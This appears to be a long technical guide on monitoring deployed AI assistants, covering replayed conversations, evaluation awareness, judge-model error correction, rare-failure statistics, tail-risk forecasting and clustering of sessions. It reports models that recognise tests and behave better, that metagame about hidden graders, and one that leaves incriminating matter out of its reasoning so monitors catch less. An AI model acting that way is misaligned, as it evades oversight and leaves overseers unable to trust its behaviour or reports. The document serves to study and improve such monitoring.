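By September 2026, OpenAI was using this method on its most capable released model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge looked for misbehaviour in the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

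### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it does with customers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several clues that can lead a model to conclude it is being tested: rigid formats such as multiple choice, artificial names, well-known test questions that the model has memorised, and inferences about why someone would ask the question. Telling the model that it is in real use doesn't remove these clues. When researchers tried this in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the measured probability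 that models took the situation for a test was still 15% to 55%.

Real conversations contain far fewer clues that suggest a test. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replayed ones and ordinary tests by asking a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the situation the model has been given, such as a hidden grader.

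| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels the record a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

On all three measures, replay is very close to real use and far from ordinary tests. Some of the real conversations labelled as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so even perfectly realistic replay wouldn't bring the share labelled as tests to zero.

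The second and third measures depend on what the model writes, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models in the study. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bank can also spoil a replay by replacing every name with a code such as "customer 1", which may make the conversation look artificial. Invented names should be ordinary ones.

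### Public conversations as a substitute

A service that receives the bank's traces can replay them. An independent researcher can't do this with ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps its users' conversations private, but can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish their chats without identifying details.

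Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether such old conversations are still useful. They took about 100,000 of them, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT use. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but too rough to determine whether a model meets a fixed limit.

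Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent ChatGPT conversations as sources for predicting the behavior of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the recent conversations. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat gives the least accurate estimates for the kinds of use that have changed most. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks than in the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviours only from a factor of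 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without evidence of what the model was uncertain about.

A public collection of conversations lets outsiders compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model. They also suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality rather than the serious misbehaviour Petri is meant to find.

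Newer sources include other public collections such as ShareChat and CodeChat, which *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with Claude Code to measure evaluation awareness. WildChat's main advantage over both sources is that it has been compared with a provider's real failure rates.

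### What replay can't reproduce

Replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the customer would have responded. If the new model asks which of two cards she has lost, there is no customer to answer. The earlier turns also contain the old model's replies, and the customer might have written different messages if the new model had been replying from the start. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. To test for failures that develop over a long exchange, OpenAI also uses simulated users who respond to each reply. It deliberately makes these conversations difficult, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in real use.

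Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new uses. If the bank adds mortgage applications to its assistant, last month's records contain none, so a larger sample won't help. Customers may attempt harder tasks when they notice that a new model is more capable.

Replays are unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Statistical methods can extend the estimates somewhat beyond the sample, but OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the rarest and most serious failures.

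Replay also doesn't reproduce harm that builds up over many sessions. It tests each new reply separately, so it can't show whether a customer would have come to depend on the new model.

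## Scoring sessions and estimating rare failure rates

Whether the bank scores replayed messages or real sessions, it needs to know how many to score and how much to trust the scores. Both questions are harder to answer for rarer failures.

### How many sessions a rare failure takes

Suppose again that in 1 session in 10,000 the assistant tells a customer that it has blocked her card when it hasn't. The chance that a random sample of n sessions contains at least one such failure is:

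1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 sessions is 9.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the bank needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 sessions. One failure is also too few to estimate the rate well. The number of failures in a sample varies by chance, by roughly its square root, so the bank needs about 100 failures to know the rate to within a fifth.

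| Failure rate | Sessions for a 95% chance of one failure | Sessions to know the rate to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |

Comparing two versions also takes many sessions. If new instructions raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the change would take about 235,000 sessions for each version, or a week of the bank's entire traffic, according to the formula used earlier for loan advice.

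Often the bank will find no failures at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. This result is called the rule of three. After n sessions without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A test of 1,000 sessions with no failures rules out only rates above 0.3%, so the bank could still have up to 3,000 failures a month. If the sample contains one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

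### Several sessions from one customer

These formulas assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same customer usually aren't. She may have an old type of account for which the blocking tool always times out, or a way of phrasing requests that the assistant always misreads. In either case, her tenth session adds little information to the first nine.

Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

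n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of sessions per customer, and ρ measures how alike one customer's sessions are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than sessions from different customers, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail together. Suppose 3,000 customers have ten sessions each, and none of the 30,000 sessions fails. If ρ = 0.3, the sessions are equivalent to about 8,100 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 2,700, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would give if all the sessions were independent. If ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 3,000 independent sessions, and the limit is 1 in 1,000.

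A random sample of 5,000 from a million sessions will seldom include the same customer many times, so the problem is small. It is much larger if the bank samples customers and includes all their sessions, as it might to look for evidence spread across sessions. Sessions from the same hour can also fail together if a tool was down.

To measure the uncertainty in such a sample, the bank can redraw whole customers at random many times and recalculate the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the equivalent for reviews of scientific papers, redrawing whole papers 10,000 times so that everything about one paper stays together. The method is useless when the sample contains no failures, because every redrawn sample will also have none. The cautious choice is then to apply the rule of three to the number of customers.

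### When false flags outnumber real failures

The bank can't read 960,000 sessions, so a judge model has to. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good sessions. In a month with 1,000,000 sessions:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good sessions | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real failures, is 90 ÷ 10,089, or 0.9%. At three minutes per session, staff would spend about 500 hours reviewing flagged sessions to find 90 failures. The raw flag rate is about a hundred times the true failure rate. The judge's 99% accuracy across all sessions is misleading, because a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

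### Correcting the count

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can work backwards from the flags. The share of sessions that the judge flags is:

flagged share = catch rate × failure rate + false-flag rate × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 article on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way for judge models. It works only if the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative. For the bank:

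(1.0089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.01%

That is exactly right, but only because the example supplies the exact error rates. A tiny mistake in the false-flag rate ruins the result:

| Assumed false-flag rate | Estimated failures per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.99% | 2.1 |
| 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 1.01% | −0.1 |

To measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 3.8 million good sessions, nearly four months of the bank's traffic. With a more realistic 1,000 sessions, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, and the corrected estimate could be anything from zero to 70 times the true rate. The catch rate matters much less, since if it were really 80%, the estimate would rise only from 1.0 to about 1.1 per 10,000.

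*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives an example of this floor. Its classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs in a labelled set and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, which is a false-flag rate of 3.2%. Whenever the classifier flagged a smaller share than that, the corrected estimate had to be set to zero.

The bank's best remedy is to have the judge read only the sessions where failures are common. All 100 unblocked cards come from the 10,000 sessions in which a tool call failed, and the trace records those errors. Within this group, the judge still catches 90 failures but wrongly flags only 99 good sessions, so precision rises from 0.9% to 48%. The correction also becomes stable, since using a false-flag rate of 0.99% instead of 1% changes the group's estimated failure rate only from 1.00% to 1.01%. This works for any failure with a recognisable precondition, but not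 for one that could happen in any session, such as an invented fee.

### Measuring the judge

To measure how often the judge catches a failure, the bank needs examples of that failure. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain 0.1 unblocked cards on average, so the bank has to use past cases or create new ones, for instance by replaying conversations with a fake tool error. If the judge catches 45 of 50 such failures, its true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. Created failures may be more obvious than real ones, which would make the judge look better than it is.

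A catch rate should cover every step between the session and the alert. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used simulated conversations to examine an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one set of 100, its automatic check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220, the judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 conversations, but the check that could block a release responded only to crashes and fixed rules, not to the judge's scores. The scoring criteria also had no category for errors in the shopping cart or in order confirmation. The judge wrote 114 notes about such errors, and it marked down 113 of those conversations under "brand voice".

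This is one company's small study, and its simulated customers deliberately favoured difficult orders. It still shows why a clean record from a judge is weak evidence. By the rule of three, 100 unflagged conversations put the flag rate below 3%, but they don't put a limit on the failure rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help either, because subtracting a false-flag rate from a flag rate of zero gives zero or less.

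People miss failures too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. If the bank measures its judge against a single reader, any failure that both the judge and the reader miss will make the catch rate look too high, and any failure that only the judge notices will count as a false flag.

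### Judges and related models

A judge's error rates measured on one assistant may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a judge's quality as J, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of incorrect answers it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, both small open models. In this subject, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies the effect of any mismatch in error rates.

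Such differences arise partly because judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Some of these judges had written the weakest answers in the group, so answer quality doesn't explain the gap. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains that studies need an outside standard, such as the other judges' rankings, because a strong model that gives its own answers high scores may simply be correct.

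Choosing a different model from the same company reduces the bias but may not remove it:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.
- *Preference Leakage* (2025) looked at models trained on text that another model had written. Its bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge had written that text itself, 8.9% when a model from the judge's series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had.
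- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it more closely.

Most of this work concerns general quality or preference, and much of it used models that are now old. It doesn't directly show that a judge overlooks false promises made by a model from its own family. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a recent finding that judges favor models from their own family when scoring against a written rubric, which is closer to what the bank does.

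Even a modest effect could mislead the bank when it changes models. Suppose two assistants both fail in 2% of sessions, but the judge catches 90% of the failures of an unrelated assistant and only 70% of those of an assistant related to it. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of successful sessions, it flags 2.8% of all sessions for the unrelated assistant and 2.4% for the related one, which therefore appears to fail about 14% less often. The bank should have people check a sample of sessions from each assistant and measure the judge's errors separately for each.

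### Two rounds of review

The bank can have a second, stronger judge reread the 10,089 flagged sessions, just as medical screening usually follows a cheap test with a better one. If the second judge also catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good sessions, it keeps 81 of the 90 real failures and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Precision rises to 45%, and staff can read the remaining 181 sessions in about nine hours. With Claude Opus 5.5, the second round would cost about $150 at the prices given earlier.

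This arithmetic assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes. If the second is related to the first and repeats half of its false flags, 5,000 of them remain and precision is only 1.6%. The second judge therefore needs to differ from the first. Giving it different evidence, such as the card system's own records, or a different task helps. In Zhang and colleagues' largest review, a second reviewer was told to try to refute each suspected problem. It confirmed 85 of 147 and explicitly rejected 22.

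Two rounds of judging make failures quicker to find, but counting them still takes a lot of reading. The 81 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the first judge missed 10 failures and the second dropped nine more. To set an upper limit on how many the first judge missed, staff would have to read some of the roughly 990,000 unflagged sessions. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 990 missed failures. Lowering that limit to about 100 would mean reading 30,000 sessions, which would take 1,500 hours.

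### Combining human labels with the judge's scores

When failures are more common, a small number of human labels can correct a large number of automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference as a way to combine a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In the version known as PPI++, which Fiedler also tests, the estimate is:

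human rate on the labelled sessions + λ × (judge's rate on all sessions − judge's rate on the labelled sessions)

The method chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. At λ = 0, it ignores the judge.

Suppose the judge marks 24% of the 50,000 Polish sessions as wrong. People check 500 of them at random and find 30% wrong, while the judge marked 25% of the same 500. With λ = 1, the estimate is 30% + (24% − 25%), or 29%. The human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the judge missed 35 of the 150 wrong sessions and wrongly flagged 10 of the 350 correct ones, the combined estimate has a margin of about 2.6 points. The bank would need nearly 1,200 human labels to get that margin without the judge.

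The gain depends on how well the judge agrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found that it agreed with human preferences only 68% of the time. The paper therefore trains a second model to predict where the judge will agree with people, and uses the judge's labels only there. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a judge should do better on a factual question, such as whether a quoted fee matches the schedule.

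Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction. They show that the basic form of prediction-powered inference becomes inaccurate if the labelled sessions have a different failure rate from current ones, which is likely when the labels are months old. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays accurate in that case, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. They also calculate margins of error that include the uncertainty about the judge. In simulations, these contained the true value about 95% of the time, while margins based on raw scores almost never did.

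PPI++ does better in Fiedler's simulations because its results deteriorate less as the judge gets worse. If the bank can label a fresh random sample for each version of its assistant, PPI++ is the safer choice. If it has only old labels, it has to use the Rogan-Gladen correction and hope that the judge's error rates are the same for the new version as for the old one. In either case, staff shouldn't choose which session to label next based on what they found in the last one, since most of these methods assume that the selection doesn't depend on earlier results.

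Lee and colleagues also ask whether the judge is worth using, since people could spend the same time labelling sessions directly. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. Direct human labelling gave a more precise estimate than every judge, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

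By their formula, with the bank's judge and a random set of labelled sessions, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only if the failure rate is above about 1.4%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, neither approach works. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem. In a sample of 500 labelled sessions with no real failures, if the judge wrongly flagged five, the estimate with λ = 1 is 0.009%, close to the true 0.01%. If it wrongly flagged four, the estimate is 0.2%, about 20 times too high.

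### Forecasting beyond the sample

A sample can still contain evidence about failures that haven't happened in it. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on pᵢ from the formula given earlier, the probability that query i produces the failure, which they call its elicitation probability. They forecast three kinds of risk:

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | How high is the largest elicitation probability among n queries? |
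| Behaviour frequency | What share of queries have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold? |
| Aggregate risk | If the model answers each of n queries once, how likely is at least one failure? |

To make a forecast, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many kinds of data, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that these points will lie close to a straight line:

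ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line by least squares and extend it to rarer queries than any in the sample. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 customer questions and the fitted line runs through the first two rows here:

| How rare the question is | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | from the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | from the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
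| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter when the question becomes ten times rarer. A straight line in ψ means the exponent shrinks by another quarter at each further tenfold step, to −2.25 and then to about −1.69. If customers ask 100,000 different questions, the bank should expect the worst to fail about once in 50 attempts, although no question in its test failed more than about once in 1,000.

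Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the top ten, underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

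A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some other forecasts missed by much more. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their untuned versions, all from 2024. In most tests, the "failure" was one exact sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because the researchers could calculate its probability directly. In a more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies per query and searched them for a key ingredient. Sometimes no query in the small set produced the ingredient more than half the time, but at least one in the larger set would. The forecast correctly warned of this in 75% of those cases.

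The judge's errors would also affect these estimates. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct replies, a question that the assistant always answers correctly would appear to fail once in 100 attempts, which would hide every elicitation probability in the table except perhaps the last. The bank needs a nearly error-free check, such as a search for the words "is now blocked" in replies that follow a tool error.

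### Later tests of the forecasts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the most direct later test, is less encouraging. It used real user messages from WildChat, labelled as toxic, to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven open models tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast of the worst of 2,050 messages, made from 250 messages, was about 60 times too low.

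They trace the error to several sources. Chance affects every forecast and tends to push it upwards when the forecast uses the ten highest scores. The true relationship may also curve away from a straight line, in either direction. The most serious problem arises when the sample lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose 1 question in 5,000 at the bank concerns an old type of account, and the assistant gets half of those wrong. A sample of 900 questions has an 84% chance of including none of them, while 90,000 questions would contain about 18. If the sample includes none, the line describes only the ordinary questions, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the others.

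Schwarzer and Niekum propose to train the model so that its riskiest inputs follow the line. This made forecasts on the WildChat messages more accurate, but they warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer. A deployer such as the bank, which can't retrain its model, can instead add examples of every account type and tool to the sample and fit a separate line for each group that is large enough.

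Better measurements of single queries would also help. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They then used estimates for 30% of a set of harmful queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and was split at random, so most questions appeared in both parts. This made the test much easier than predicting the risk from new questions.

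Their method requires the model's weights, which the bank doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes one that needs only the model's replies. It estimates probabilities over an artificial distribution of prompts that the tester specifies, so the estimates would apply to the bank's customers only if those prompts resembled the customers' questions.

Even a good forecast can fail when the traffic changes. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they didn't test what happens otherwise. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in a game where users try to extract a secret password from a model. When they based the forecast on the mildest attempts and applied it to the more aggressive ones, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical overall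 and still differ by any amount at the extremes. The bank's ordinary monthly statistics could therefore look unchanged while its worst-case risk grew.

Users who adapt are harder still to forecast, because they search for the failure. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with Llama-3.1-8B. Without any rewording, the same model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of test questions when each was asked once, and to 74% at least once when each was asked 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continuously from live traffic, which would help with gradual changes in what customers ask but would give little warning of someone who tries 25 wordings in an afternoon.

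## Grouping sessions to find unexpected patterns

A judge model counts only the failures that somebody has described to it. Suppose the bank used to ask customers to fill in a form before travelling abroad. It abolished the form in spring, but an old help page stayed in the assistant's document collection, so the assistant still tells travellers to look for the form. No probe or scoring criterion mentions the form.

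A service can look for a fault like this by grouping similar sessions and checking for odd groups. If the travellers' sessions end up in one group and those customers complain unusually often that the answer was wrong, an employee has good reason to read a few of the sessions.

Starting from a fixed list of failures is risky even for experts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an early list its author drew up for their own project left out the failures that dominated the project's traces.

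### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process in detail. At the bank, it would work like this:

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a session. Ordinary code computes some facets, such as the number of messages. A small language model writes others, such as a one-sentence summary of what the customer wanted, and leaves out names and other private details.
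2. **Embed.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each session to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its sessions and repeats both steps until the groups settle. There can be thousands of clusters.
4. **Describe.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, plus some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
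5. **Build a hierarchy.** The software groups similar clusters under broader headings, so that "Announce a trip abroad" might sit under "Travel and foreign payments".
6. **Hide small groups.** Analysts see only clusters with enough sessions and enough different accounts. A further model removes any description that still contains private information.

Analysts can then browse the clusters as a tree or a map and colour them by another facet, such as how often the assistant refused a request.

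The question asked in the first step determines which sessions are grouped together. If the bank asks what each customer wanted, the sessions are grouped by topic. If it asks what the assistant recommended, the 20,000 sessions in which the assistant suggested the same charity would stand out as one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues found that kinds of conversation blend into one another, so the boundaries between clusters are also partly arbitrary.

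They estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At the current prices given earlier, the bank could process its whole month of a million longer sessions for about $250. It therefore doesn't need to rely on a sample, which could miss any rare patterns.

### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the chats into small clusters, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting topic. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. On a second set of chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right.

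This task is easier than the bank's because the list of topics already existed. When Clio also had to generate the broad headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An unexpected fault could easily go unnoticed under a heading like that.

People also checked each step on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some of the requests.

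### What Anthropic found with it

Anthropic used Clio to catch an aggregate-only failure in real use. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search engine keywords, all on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

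Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of how much damage a character could do. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. In a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations.

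The comparison depends on Claude's ratings being correct. They correlated well with human ratings on 200 conversations (0.84), but a cluster would look normal if Claude and the classifiers misjudged its subject in the same way.

In these cases, grouping exposed faults and abuse that other checks had missed. Nobody knows how many spam operations were running, so we can't tell from these cases how much grouping overlooks. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent.

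### Grouping the runs of agents

Grouping by topic is less useful for agents, whose runs can last for hundreds of steps. Runs on the same task can fail for unrelated reasons, and one kind of failure can occur across different tasks. Newer systems therefore group steps, sequences of steps or errors.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds and clusters every message, tool call and tool result, without having a language model read each one. Each run becomes a sequence of cluster labels, which an analyst can search for odd transitions. At the bank, a transition from "tool returns an error" to "assistant confirms success" would expose the failed card blocks, whatever else the customer had discussed. Dar warns that clustering long text is hard, partly because a step may contain large blocks of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

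*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) groups whole runs by the path they took. It split 1,666 failed runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, into two groups. In 44% of the runs, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits and continued for about 99 steps. In the other 56%, it gave up after about 29 steps but nearly always submitted a result. These two faults need different fixes, and a summary of the task would not distinguish them. The method revealed almost nothing about a second set of 123 failures, because it put all but one in the same group.

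K-means can hide unusual errors because it assigns every item to a cluster, even items that resemble nothing else. *AgentCompass* (2025) first identifies the errors in each trace and then groups them with HDBSCAN. This algorithm looks for dense regions and can leave isolated items unclustered, so a strange error stays visible as an exception.

Cluster descriptions can also be too vague to act on. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. At the bank, "The assistant gave outdated information" would probably fail this test, since it also fits sessions with an old fee. "The assistant told a traveller to use the abolished form" might pass.

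### When a cluster becomes a suspect

With 5,000 clusters, the bank needs a way to decide which to read first. It can use one from drug safety. Regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug without trouble. They therefore calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of one drug's reports that mention, say, liver damage, divided by the corresponding share for all other drugs.

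Suppose the bank flags every session in which the customer says that the answer was wrong. This general sign of trouble requires no knowledge of the fault. The travellers' cluster has 2,000 sessions, of which 40 are flagged. Of the other 998,000 sessions, 1,000 are flagged. The ratio is:

(40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 998,000) = 2% ÷ 0.1% ≈ 20

Travellers complain roughly 20 times as often as other customers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 27. This ratio is nearly the same as the lift in OpenAI's guide, which divides by the share among all sessions instead of only those outside the cluster.

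The number of sessions matters as well as the ratio. A cluster of 50 sessions with one complaint also has a ratio of 20, but about 5% of clusters that size would contain at least one complaint by chance. At the normal rate, the travellers' cluster should have two complaints, so chance can't plausibly explain its 40.

A high ratio can have a cause other than a fault in the application. Travellers may be in a hurry and quicker to complain. If a judge model supplies the flags, it may wrongly flag sessions on one subject, as Anthropic's classifiers did with Dungeons & Dragons. An employee can read all 40 sessions in two hours and would soon notice the form.

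The ratio works for any recorded attribute, not just complaints. Tamkin and colleagues used a similar one to compare languages, and found that elder care came up more often than usual in Japanese and Chinese conversations. The bank could compare two versions of its instructions or two age groups to find patterns in sessions with no visible fault. If it clustered sessions by the advice given, it could notice the gap in loan advice between older and younger customers. But that gap, 12% against 10%, is a ratio of only 1.2, so a list sorted by ratio would put it far below the travellers even though it affects many more people. The bank should therefore also sort by number of sessions.

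### False alarms from thousands of comparisons

For each cluster, a statistical test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cluster were no different from the rest. If the bank tests 5,000 clusters at the 5% level and none has a real problem, it will get about 250 false alarms. If it tests 20 attributes in each cluster, it will get about 5,000 false alarms.

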